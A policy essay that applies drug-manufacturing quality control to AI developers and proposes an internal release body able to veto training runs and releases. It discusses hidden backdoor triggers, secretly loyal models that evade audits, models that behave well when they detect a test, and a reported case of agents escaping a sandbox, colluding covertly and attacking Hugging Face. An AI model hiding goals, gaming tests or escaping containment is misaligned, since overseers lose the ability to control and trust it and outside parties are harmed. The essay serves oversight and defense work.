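Drug companies keep reserve samples of each batch, and a developer could likewise store a copy of the approved model where the deployment team can't change it. An auditor could send the same questions to the stored copy and the deployed model and compare the answers. Small differences between computers would cause some mismatches, so the auditor would need to know how much variation is normal. The comparison would probably catch the change if the developer swapped the model for everyone, but not if it did so for only a few chosen customers.

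### A missing dataset

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its tests and risks. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic disclosed that early versions of Opus 4 were too willing to follow harmful system prompts. In tests, they would help with things like planning a terrorist attack. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a dataset meant to prevent this out of training, and reported that restoring it largely solved the problem.

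In a drug factory this would be a missing ingredient. The person who verifies each addition should notice on the day. If they don't, the omission is a deviation, and the quality unit won't release the batch until it is satisfied with the investigation. A quality unit looking at Opus 4 would probably have asked:

- When did the dataset drop out, and who last changed the list of datasets?
- Which checkpoints did the team train without it, and did anybody use them to write training data or grade other models?
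- Was anything else missing?
- Is a model that gets the dataset late the same as one that gets it at the planned point in training?
- Does "largely" meet the limit that the company set beforehand?

To Anthropic's credit, its tests found the symptom, which pointed to the cause. If the missing dataset had dealt with a behaviour that nobody tested, Anthropic might have released the model without it. Software that compared the approved list of datasets with the ones used would have caught the omission in seconds, whether or not anyone tested for the behaviour.

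Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic left the data out on purpose. But an insider could weaken a model by leaving data out, and a reviewer checking the training data for poisoned examples would find none. Asking who changed the list helps prevent honest mistakes from recurring and may identify a culprit if the change was deliberate.

### What random tests miss

Suppose the coding assistant inserts a security flaw on one prompt in 10 million. If the release body tests 100,000 prompts picked at random from real use, the formula for contaminated vials gives a 99% chance that it finds no flaw. It would need to test about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of finding one. If customers send the assistant a billion prompts a day, it will insert about 100 flaws a day.

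Those figures apply to accidental behaviour, where the bad prompts are scattered at random among the others. Someone who hides a behaviour on purpose can choose when it appears, for example only after a password of 12 random letters. There are about 10^17 such passwords, so neither testers nor ordinary users will hit on the right one by luck, and running more tests on ordinary prompts won't help find the behaviour.

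An attacker can also combine triggers. IAPS describes a coding model that inserts flaws only when its input contains both signs of an American codebase and a particular name, such as a company's, that wouldn't come up in the developer's tests. If two triggers each appear independently in one prompt in 10,000, they appear together in one in 100 million, and 100,000 random tests will miss the behaviour 99.9% of the time.

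Unlike a contaminated vial, which grows microbes no matter who examines it, a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. An insider who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them, so Forethought suggests that developers may need to restrict details of their audits to a few people.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Instead of picking prompts at random, auditors can question a model about its aims, look inside it, or search its training data for clues. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works. They trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the software that grades answers during training, even by exploiting that software's known errors. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

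Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. Because the test involved only one model and four teams, skill or luck may explain part of the difference, but the result supports giving a release body the weights and the data. US drug rules require companies to give their quality units access to laboratories, and a release body that could only chat with the model would be much worse equipped than those units.

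Human teams are expensive, and they can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator instead. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. After investigating each model, the agent made 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

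The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% when it also had the best of the 12 extra tools. That tool used a second model to write many different openings, which the target then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned from examples of it. The hardest group had learned from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training not to admit the behaviour. On these models the average success rate was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped with some easier models, but on average they made the agent slightly worse at auditing the hardest ones.

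The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. But the scoring was generous, because a release body that receives ten suspicions from an auditor, of which at most one is right, still has to work out which one to act on. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added through narrow extra training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely.

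### Audits for secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested the threat more directly. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user with extreme views was considering violence or sabotage that would help the politician, the models encouraged it. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

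The training data also contained near misses, such as similar conversations about a different politician, in which the model refused. These made the loyalty much harder to find by accident. The model showed it in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, but in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without near misses showed it in 19% of the conversations about other politicians.

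Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five prompting methods, collecting 30 replies for each. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and neither did those who also knew what kind of situation triggered it. When auditors knew the politician's name, between 0% and 17% of replies revealed the loyalty, depending on the method and the model.

Those rates could still be enough for a release body, which needs only one genuine giveaway to start an investigation. Once the auditors had the name, each of the three models produced at least one reply in 150 that revealed its loyalty. The loyalty was harder to find in three further models, where the researchers had mixed the loyal examples into a larger amount of ordinary data. Two of these produced one revealing reply each, and the third produced none.

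A release body should therefore list the people and organisations that a model might secretly serve, and test the model for loyalty to each by name. The list should include the chief executive and the head of research. Staff who report to them may be reluctant to add their names, which is a practical reason for the body to be independent.

The list of names won't be enough if the auditor also has to guess the triggering situation. Suppose there are 200 names and 500 plausible situations, which make 100,000 pairs. At 20 automated conversations per pair, as in one of Lamerton and Roger's audits, the auditor would need 2 million conversations. The auditor would also need to compare each result with an unaltered model's, because even the unaltered models sometimes gave loyal-looking replies to extreme prompts.

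Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of the three mixed datasets, which were 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% loyal examples. The most worrying rating went to 7, 5 and 3 conversations respectively, of which 5, 3 and 1 were loyal examples. The samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 loyal examples, so the top rating probably caught between a third and a half of them. That is enough to alert a reviewer who can then stop the run, though it would be poor for a filter that has to remove every bad example.

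Installing the loyalty also took the full training set of about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor in the same 7-billion-parameter model took fewer than 1,000 examples. An insider would find it hard to add that many conversations unnoticed at a developer that tracks every file. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker might use subliminal methods to make the data look innocent. They didn't try examining the model's internals, which may detect the loyalty better than questioning the model does.

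In January 2026, Forethought guessed that an audit based only on a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. That guess now seems too optimistic for narrow loyalties like this one. It may still be right for broad loyalties, since auditors have more to notice when a model looks for chances to help its patron in every conversation.

### A model can act before anyone approves it

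Unlike a vial in quarantine, which sits on a shelf and does nothing, a model has to run to be tested. Developers often let it write code, use tools and attack simulated computers during training and testing.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's report on the breach, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

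A veto over release would not have prevented this harm, because it happened during the kind of test that a release body would want to see before deciding.

OpenAI then put much more of its training and testing under automatic monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

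This resembles quarantine, since the run stops unless somebody can show that it is safe. The research team may be eager to continue, so a release body could put someone on call who has no stake in the run.

OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the restricted system meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like by then.

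The system had a real test in September, during the escape that led OpenAI to halt training for 11 days. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was fast, but the model was already online by then. OpenAI now says frontier training should have no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training systems, to find weaknesses before another model does.

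### Approvals before and during training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring documentation before a frontier training run continues. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict.

Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, staff and AI agents would check the training data. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the model if the rate passes a set limit. They would store transcripts of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and monitoring software would pause a run when it detects serious trouble. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to a model's later use by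 employees or customers.

Batch records and specifications do much of this in a drug factory. A release body would add someone outside the training team who could read the documents and refuse to let the run continue. Drug regulation has a precedent for this too, since quality units also approve or reject in-process material.

The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's proposal suggest that a release body should approve at least five decisions before public release:

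- **Starting a large run.** The body would check the data, the environments, the rewards and the sandbox.
- **Giving the model new tools or network access.** A model that can only produce text in a closed system can do far less damage than one that can run programs.
- **Continuing past a set point.** This could be a number of training steps, a jump in ability or an unexplained deviation.
- **Running a dangerous test.** A hacking test with the model's usual refusals switched off needs its own approval, because the test itself may cause harm.
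- **Letting employees use the model.** The body should be strictest about work on the next model, which a secretly loyal model could corrupt.

Developers run many small experiments, and a body that had to approve each one would soon start approving them without proper review. It could exempt runs below a certain size, as long as nobody could use the resulting checkpoints outside the team. An insider might still use an exempt run to train a copy of an approved model to be loyal to them, so the identity check on the model in service would matter more.

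Whether to allow internal use is the hardest of these decisions because that use also produces evidence about how the model fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company gave to a limited number of employees. The employees encountered kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

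If a release body had banned all internal use until the model passed every test, OpenAI might not have learned of these failures until customers found them. A better rule would be to approve internal use in stages, starting with a few people, ordinary tasks and no access to sensitive systems. Employees would know the model was still being tested, and the body could withdraw its approval the same day a problem appeared.

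### What a rejection costs

A drug company that makes 100 batches a year at $2 million each loses 1% of its annual output when its quality unit rejects one. An AI developer may produce only three or four major models a year. If training one costs $500 million, rejecting it could cost as much as rejecting 250 of those batches, not counting the customers who leave for a competitor while the developer tries again.

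People tend to demand stronger evidence when more money is at stake, so a doubt that would be enough to reject a batch of vials might not be enough to block a model's release. Blocking a release is easier when the company has something else to sell. OpenAI, for example, was still selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Safety checks also take computing power to keep running. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the model activity it covers, although this varies a lot between tasks.

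An AI developer rarely has to discard all its work when a fault is found, because it can go back to an earlier checkpoint. A drug company has no such option with 40,000 contaminated vials. Suppose a reinforcement learning run lasts 60 days and costs $1 million a day, and on day 60 the release body finds that a faulty environment entered the run on day 45. The team can restart from the last checkpoint of day 44 and repeat 16 days of training, which costs $16 million instead of the $60 million needed to repeat the whole run.

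This works only if the company has kept its checkpoints and knows when the fault began. Storage is relatively cheap. If each saved copy takes up 14 terabytes, including the extra files needed to resume training, 60 daily copies take up 840 terabytes and cost about $17,000 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. The software should record each copy's hash when saving it, or somebody could tamper with the checkpoint the company later relies on without being detected.

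If the training record doesn't show when the fault began, the team can test the checkpoint from day 30, then one from day 15 or day 45 depending on the result, and so on. Six rounds would be enough to find the right day out of 60, provided the tests reliably detect the fault, which they may not do if somebody has hidden it.

Training the fault out of the finished model takes less work than going back to an earlier checkpoint. This is often reasonable after an accident, as when Anthropic restored its missing dataset, but it is risky after tampering. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which backdoors survived safety training, and in which training against a backdoor sometimes taught the model to hide it. If the release body suspects an insider, the company should go back to a checkpoint from before that person had access, even if this means repeating months of pretraining.

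A rejection wastes the least money when it comes before the expensive run. While its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study how its models behaved and to check its safeguards. Drug companies similarly make small trial batches before committing a whole production line. Trial runs are a good way to find faulty environments and badly designed rewards, but they are less useful against an insider, who can leave the small runs alone and tamper only with the large one.

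## The argument from drug manufacturing, premise by premise

The case for giving AI developers something like a quality unit rests on four premises:

1. People under pressure to ship a product should not be the only judges of whether it ships.
2. In drug manufacturing, a separate unit with the power to reject has kept bad batches from patients.
3. An AI developer can reproduce the conditions behind that result.
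4. Such a unit can also catch or deter covert tampering.

Anyone who accepts the first three premises has a reason to set up a release body to defend against commercial pressure. The case for using that body to stop insiders from altering a model's goals also depends on the fourth premise.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the premises here are reconstructed from writers who each make part of it. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by the physician mxschons (2024), is the nearest comparison. It covers budgets, testing and outside checks, and mentions good manufacturing practice (GMP), but not the quality unit's veto. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want somebody at each AI lab to have the authority to stop training or release. They list fifty older precedents, including football referees and the annual testing of Britain's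 coins, but not drug quality units.

Other writers instead apply drug rules to the AI that drug companies use. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) explains how FDA applied the quality-unit rule to Purolea's AI-written procedures. Pharma Now's *Is AI Governance in Pharma New GMP* compares a Qualified Person signing off a batch to someone signing off an AI system's outputs.

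### Inspection and prevention

Few people would reject outright the idea that people under pressure should not judge their own work, and the idea owes little to the drug industry. A more serious objection is that adding a judge is the wrong remedy. In 1950 the American statistician W. Edwards Deming told Japanese executives that they were wrong to pursue quality by hiring more inspectors. He later advised companies to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". Inspectors find defects only after they occur, miss some, and do not fix the cause.

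*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, applies this to AI. It counts test attacks, evaluations and output filters as inspection, which is necessary but comes too late. Inspection is also harder for AI than for most products, because a model can reach hundreds of millions of users within months, those users write prompts that no tester imagined, and even the model's developers often can't see what is wrong inside it. On this view, a release body would add one more inspection at the end of the process.

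Suppose that one candidate model in ten has a serious flaw, and that a release body catches 80% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 candidates, two flawed models reach users. If better training methods cut the flaw rate to one in 100, only one flawed model reaches users, even without a release body. Deming was right that prevention can do more than inspection. But a developer that used both would release one flawed model per 500 candidates, and it would need some form of inspection to know whether the new training methods had worked.

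Quality units also do much of their work before a drug is made, by approving ingredients and procedures. Deming's objection is therefore strongest against a release body that only tests finished models, and much weaker against one that also approves training data and environments.

The essay proposes to stabilise a model's internal workings during training so that failures never form. Its author's team is developing a technology for this, and the essay contains no test results. In an April 2026 reply, a reader named Remy Wehrung pointed out that high-stakes industries have tended to combine safe design, monitoring in operation and later oversight.

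Like Rosenbacke and colleagues, the essay cites the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. The essay blames the design. Boeing moved the engines forward, which changed how the aircraft handled, then tried to compensate with software and pilot training. Rosenbacke and colleagues blame the regulator for letting Boeing check much of its own aircraft. Both explanations can be true, since a better design would have prevented the problem, and a checker with no delivery date to meet might have refused the design Boeing chose.

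### How much credit the quality unit deserves

The claim that quality units have kept bad batches from patients is literally true, since Johnson & Johnson rejected a contaminated batch of Covid-19 vaccine. But one success doesn't show how often quality units work, and no study separates their effect from that of the rest of good manufacturing practice (GMP).

Even a complete list of rejected batches would not show how many bad batches quality units kept from patients, because companies would have held back many of them anyway. Suppose a factory makes 20 bad batches. The production manager, who also wants to avoid a recall, would have stopped 15 of them without a quality unit. The unit rejects those 15 and four of the other five. That makes 19 rejections, but only four of those batches would otherwise have reached patients.

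An example from Rosenbacke and colleagues has the same difficulty. For four centuries the Catholic Church paid an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against every candidate for sainthood. After Pope John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983, he canonised more saints than any pope before him. Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly observe that canonising more saints doesn't mean choosing them better, but the increase also doesn't show that the devil's advocate had been stopping the right candidates.

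A partial reply is that a veto and the evidence behind it each give little protection without the other. A laboratory that finds microbes in a vial protects nobody if the company ships the batch anyway, and a quality unit with a veto but no laboratory has to guess which batches to reject. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) similarly treats the combination of required experiments and a veto as the essential feature of the government's approval of new drugs. This interdependence helps explain why nobody has isolated the quality unit's effect. A developer that copies the veto but leaves out the records and tests therefore can't expect the same benefits.

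AI developers could collect better evidence than drug companies have collected. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against judging a supervisor by the number of stops, since frequent stops may result from either vigilant checking or careless production. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. A developer could have its launch team record its own decision before the release body announced a verdict. After a few dozen datasets and checkpoints, the disagreements would show how much difference the body made, though not which side was right.

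### What an AI developer would have to copy

Drug companies can write down in advance what counts as a failure, partly because they know a good deal about what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have well-tested ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. Carpenter doubts that people know this much about AI. They may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone give each a probability. He calls this Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for a risk that nobody can quantify.

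mxschons replies that developers should narrow the uses they approve until they can test them properly. Drug companies never declare a drug safe in general, only for certain patients and conditions. He also wants AI developers to set an acceptable rate of failure and run enough tests to check it. To be 95% confident that fewer than one well-funded group in 1,000 could get dangerous help from a model, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a single success. At $1 million per attempt, that would cost $3 billion, about 100 times as much as the large clinical trial he compares it with.

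No developer is likely to pay that for each model. Some specifications are much cheaper to check, such as a rule that every training file must have a known source, or a limit on how often a model exceeds its permissions in a set of simulated tasks. A release body could enforce these now and use its judgement about the rest, but its decisions would become easier to dispute as it relied more on judgement.

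mxschons estimates that drug companies spend 50–90% of their research and development budgets on safety and quality, against low single-digit percentages at AI developers. The gap is striking, but most of the drug companies' figure comes from clinical trials, laboratory and animal studies, and candidates that failed. Process development and manufacturing together account for only about 10% of the total. His figures are therefore an argument for much more testing, and only a small part of them has anything to do with quality units.

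**Reviewers.** Drug companies can hire from an established profession of quality staff. Few people outside AI developers could read a training record and see what was wrong with it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that many people with that skill have worked for a developer or soon will. An internal body has an advantage because it can recruit from the training teams, but a reviewer who hopes to return to one of those teams may not want to reject its work.

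Reviewers also need time. Some OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. If a company finished a model every 110 days and one team needed 150 days to review each one, the team would fall 40 days further behind with every model. The company would have to hire more reviewers, slow down or accept shallower reviews, and competition may tempt it to accept the shallower reviews.

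**Competitors.** Every company that sells drugs in the United States must have a quality unit, but a developer that gave a release body a veto would be acting alone. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on the military use of AI research, illustrate the problem with a small mathematical model. Each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, and its payoff depends on *r* and on *R*, the average restraint of its competitors:

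payoff = 0.8(1 − *r*)*R* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The first term is the advantage of being less restrained than careful competitors, the second is the prestige of appearing ethical, and the third is the cost of restraint. An institution does best by choosing *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*R*)/1.2. If everyone reasons this way, they all settle at 0.15, close to no restraint. If some competitors became more careful and raised the average, *R*, to 0.25, the best choice for the others would fall to about 0.08, so in this model caution by some developers makes the rest slightly less restrained.

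The numbers are invented, so the result is only an illustration. Sahoo and colleagues avoid that result by assuming a veto that holds everyone to the same level, which a release body at one company can't do. Customers might instead reward caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that hospitals and banks will prefer models whose checking they can defend to patients and regulators, but concede that this works only if buyers ask about the checking. Competition also didn't stop OpenAI from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though the company had another flagship to sell.

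**Enforcement.** A drug company that ships a rejected batch risks FDA enforcement. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Effective systems had clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, penalties, and an institution with enough authority and expertise. When one of these was weak, companies complied less. The paper rated self-regulation by AI developers low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that developers would comply.

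Their subject was security, not model quality, but a release body would have the same gap. It could write requirements and check compliance inside the company, but it couldn't punish a chief executive who ignored it. Some outside checking may be coming. Connecticut passed legislation in May 2026 to establish independent verification organisations for AI, according to a press release from the advocacy group Fathom cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). For now, developers can copy the records, the separation of duties and the internal veto, but not the legal force behind them.

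### Covert tampering

Drug rules assume that the usual threats are mistakes and shortcuts. mxschons similarly distinguishes safety, which drug development tests thoroughly, from security against people who would use a product to harm others. For security, he thinks AI developers must look beyond drug development. He is concerned with misuse by outsiders, but the problem is even more serious with tampering by insiders, because they may control the evidence that a release body sees.

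They may also control the release body. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model could appoint compliant reviewers or dismiss one who asked about an unexplained dataset. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire a supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. A release body whose members depend on the chief executive for their jobs and pensions would offer little protection against him or her, however much authority its charter gave it.

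*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A release body has better daily access than most auditors but less independence, so it probably can't rule out deception by the company's leaders either.

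The best reply is that a release body can deter tampering even if it can't rule it out. Suppose an insider needs the help or silence of three colleagues, each of whom has a 10% chance of reporting the plan. The chance that at least one reports it is 27%. If separate teams control the approvals and the logs, so that the insider needs five people, the chance rises to 41%. That risk would deter many people from a crime that could end their career, but it might not deter someone who expected the model to bring them enormous power. Such a person would also choose accomplices more carefully than this calculation assumes.

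Better precedents for this part of the problem exist outside the drug industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the US Air Force's rules for nuclear weapons, which require two officers to turn two keys at the same moment, with the keys too far apart for one person to reach both. The instruction containing these rules is about controlling and detecting tampering. They also cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software that could kill astronauts. They offer these as illustrations, not as evidence that such rules would work for AI. Still, a developer worried about insiders has more reason to copy the two-key rule than the sterility test.

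A board committee could appoint the release body's members for fixed terms, set their pay, and require that an outside auditor be told of any dismissal. These measures would help protect the body from a head of research, but much less from a founder who controls the board. The precedent therefore gives only modest support to the claim about tampering, mostly by showing how to make forgery require more work and more people.

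### The power of a body that can only refuse

A release body could itself become a danger. Its members might block a model until the company promoted their friends or dropped a project they disliked. A faction that captured the body could also decide which models the company released, and this would give the faction real power if those models were important enough.

The proposal's main safeguard is that the body can reject models but not build them. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could stop things but not run them. But they also call refusing to grant money Parliament's oldest weapon, and the power to refuse can be used to extract concessions on other matters.

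A corrupt release body's power would depend partly on what the training team submits. If the team submits ten checkpoints at once, the body can pick its favourite by rejecting the other nine. If the team submits them one at a time, the body needs nine separate rejections to reach the same checkpoint, and somebody is likely to notice. The body cannot obtain a model that nobody submitted, so it would need an accomplice in the training team to get a secretly loyal one.

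Written reasons make abuse harder. Members who wanted to block a model out of spite would have to cite a requirement that the company had already accepted and claim that the model failed it, and other people could check the claim. This works well when the stated reason is a missing dataset, but less well when it is "concerning behaviour", which a reviewer will find in any large model after studying it for long enough. The lack of agreed specifications therefore weakens this safeguard as well.

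An appeal would correct some mistaken or malicious rejections, but an appeal to the chief executive would let them overrule the veto just when the company most wants to launch. US drug rules avoid this by providing no appeal to management. An AI developer could send appeals to board members with no role in the launch, or to an outside panel, set a short deadline for the decision, and keep the model in quarantine until the appeal is decided.

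Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit the power further by letting an emergency stop expire unless an independent body extended it. They would also publish the name and reasons of anyone who overrode a stop. An expiry date protects the company from a release body that blocks a model in bad faith. It may also let executives wait out an honest rejection, particularly if the independent body is slow or short of experts.

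These safeguards deal with wrongful rejections. A corrupt body could do more harm by approving a model it knew had been altered, and the team that got its approval would have no reason to appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, so that others can review them. Similarly, an auditor could re-examine a random sample of a release body's approvals. Somebody would then have to check the auditor, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that this problem has no final solution.

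Sahoo and colleagues accept that hostile actors might capture a veto body. They would let it act only on triggers set in advance, have a group make its decisions, allow appeals and protect members from retaliation. They would also give full voting seats to representatives of the people a technology may harm. A release body chosen by the company has no such members, so it might reject models that threaten the company's interests but overlook harm to people who aren't the company's customers.

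### Checks from outside the company

A developer could also leave the decision to people it doesn't employ. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes a regulator modelled on the FDA. Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors with deep access to the company, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor who works inside the company but doesn't answer to it.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the outsiders could stop |
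|---|---|---|
| Regulator (Ada Lovelace Institute) | Government, partly through fees on developers | A model's entry to the market |
| Auditors (Brundage and colleagues) | Not settled, but they want less dependence on the audited company | Nothing directly |
| Supervisor (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | A pooled fund from the participating developers | A short published list of actions |

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts and studied how FDA regulates its riskiest class of medical devices. It wants governments to require developers to give notice of large training runs, document their datasets, and get approval before putting a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other products build on) on the market. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe, with help from third-party audits. The institute acknowledges that compliance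 costs could favour large companies, that FDA's methods suit products with narrow uses, and that a regulator may come to rely too heavily on the industry's experts.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. FDA has power over drug companies because they can't sell a new drug without its approval, and AI companies face no similar requirement. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA's methods fit finished applications, such as a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients, better than the general models underneath them. For general models, it sees more promise in how financial regulators handle system-wide risks.

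Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, lists three assumptions behind drug approval: the regulator can identify the product, identify the company and the places where it works, and list the likely harms and estimate their probability. None of them fully holds for AI. A release body avoids the first two difficulties because it can identify a checkpoint by its hash and works inside a known company, but it would still struggle to list the harms.

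A regulator of this kind would do a different job from a quality unit. FDA approves a drug's design, and the quality unit then judges every batch made to that design. Each major AI model is both a new design and a single batch, so a regulator and a release body would examine the same checkpoint. The regulator could therefore take over the final decision on public release. But it would receive the model late, perhaps months after employees had begun to use it, and would depend on documents from the developer. A developer could misreport its own tests, as Ranbaxy did when it gave FDA false dates for its stability tests.

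An FDA-style regulator would therefore support an internal release body more than replace it. The regulator would provide the penalties that the release body lacks, and the release body would help ensure that the regulator received accurate records. The AI Now Institute suggests that documentation requirements alone would make AI companies more accountable internally and give enforcers records to use later. Carpenter argues that one form of regulation needn't exclude another. One reason to keep some of the power inside companies is that a government veto covers every developer, so whoever captured the regulator could favour one company's models across the whole market. A corrupt release body could interfere only with its own company's models.

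Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how executives make safety decisions. The auditors would need access to training processes, governance records and staff. Their findings would lapse when the model or its surroundings changed in ways that undermined them. The auditors would have to follow rules on conflicts of interest, and a separate body could withdraw their accreditation. But they would only verify and report, and the consequences would come from customers, insurers and governments that acted on the reports. They would therefore support an internal unit but couldn't replace it. Their role would be much like an internal auditor's, with more independence and less daily contact.

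The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe comes closest to a replacement. The supervisor would have an employee's access but would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. They could halt very large training runs, the release of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. These powers would at first rest on a contract, so a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight needs a law. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions like these.

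Such a supervisor could take over the largest decisions from a release body and make them more independently. Somebody inside the company would still have to approve the thousands of datasets, environments and smaller checkpoints that come first, and the supervisor would need that person's records. The supervisor would also have to be willing to use its power to stop a release. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.
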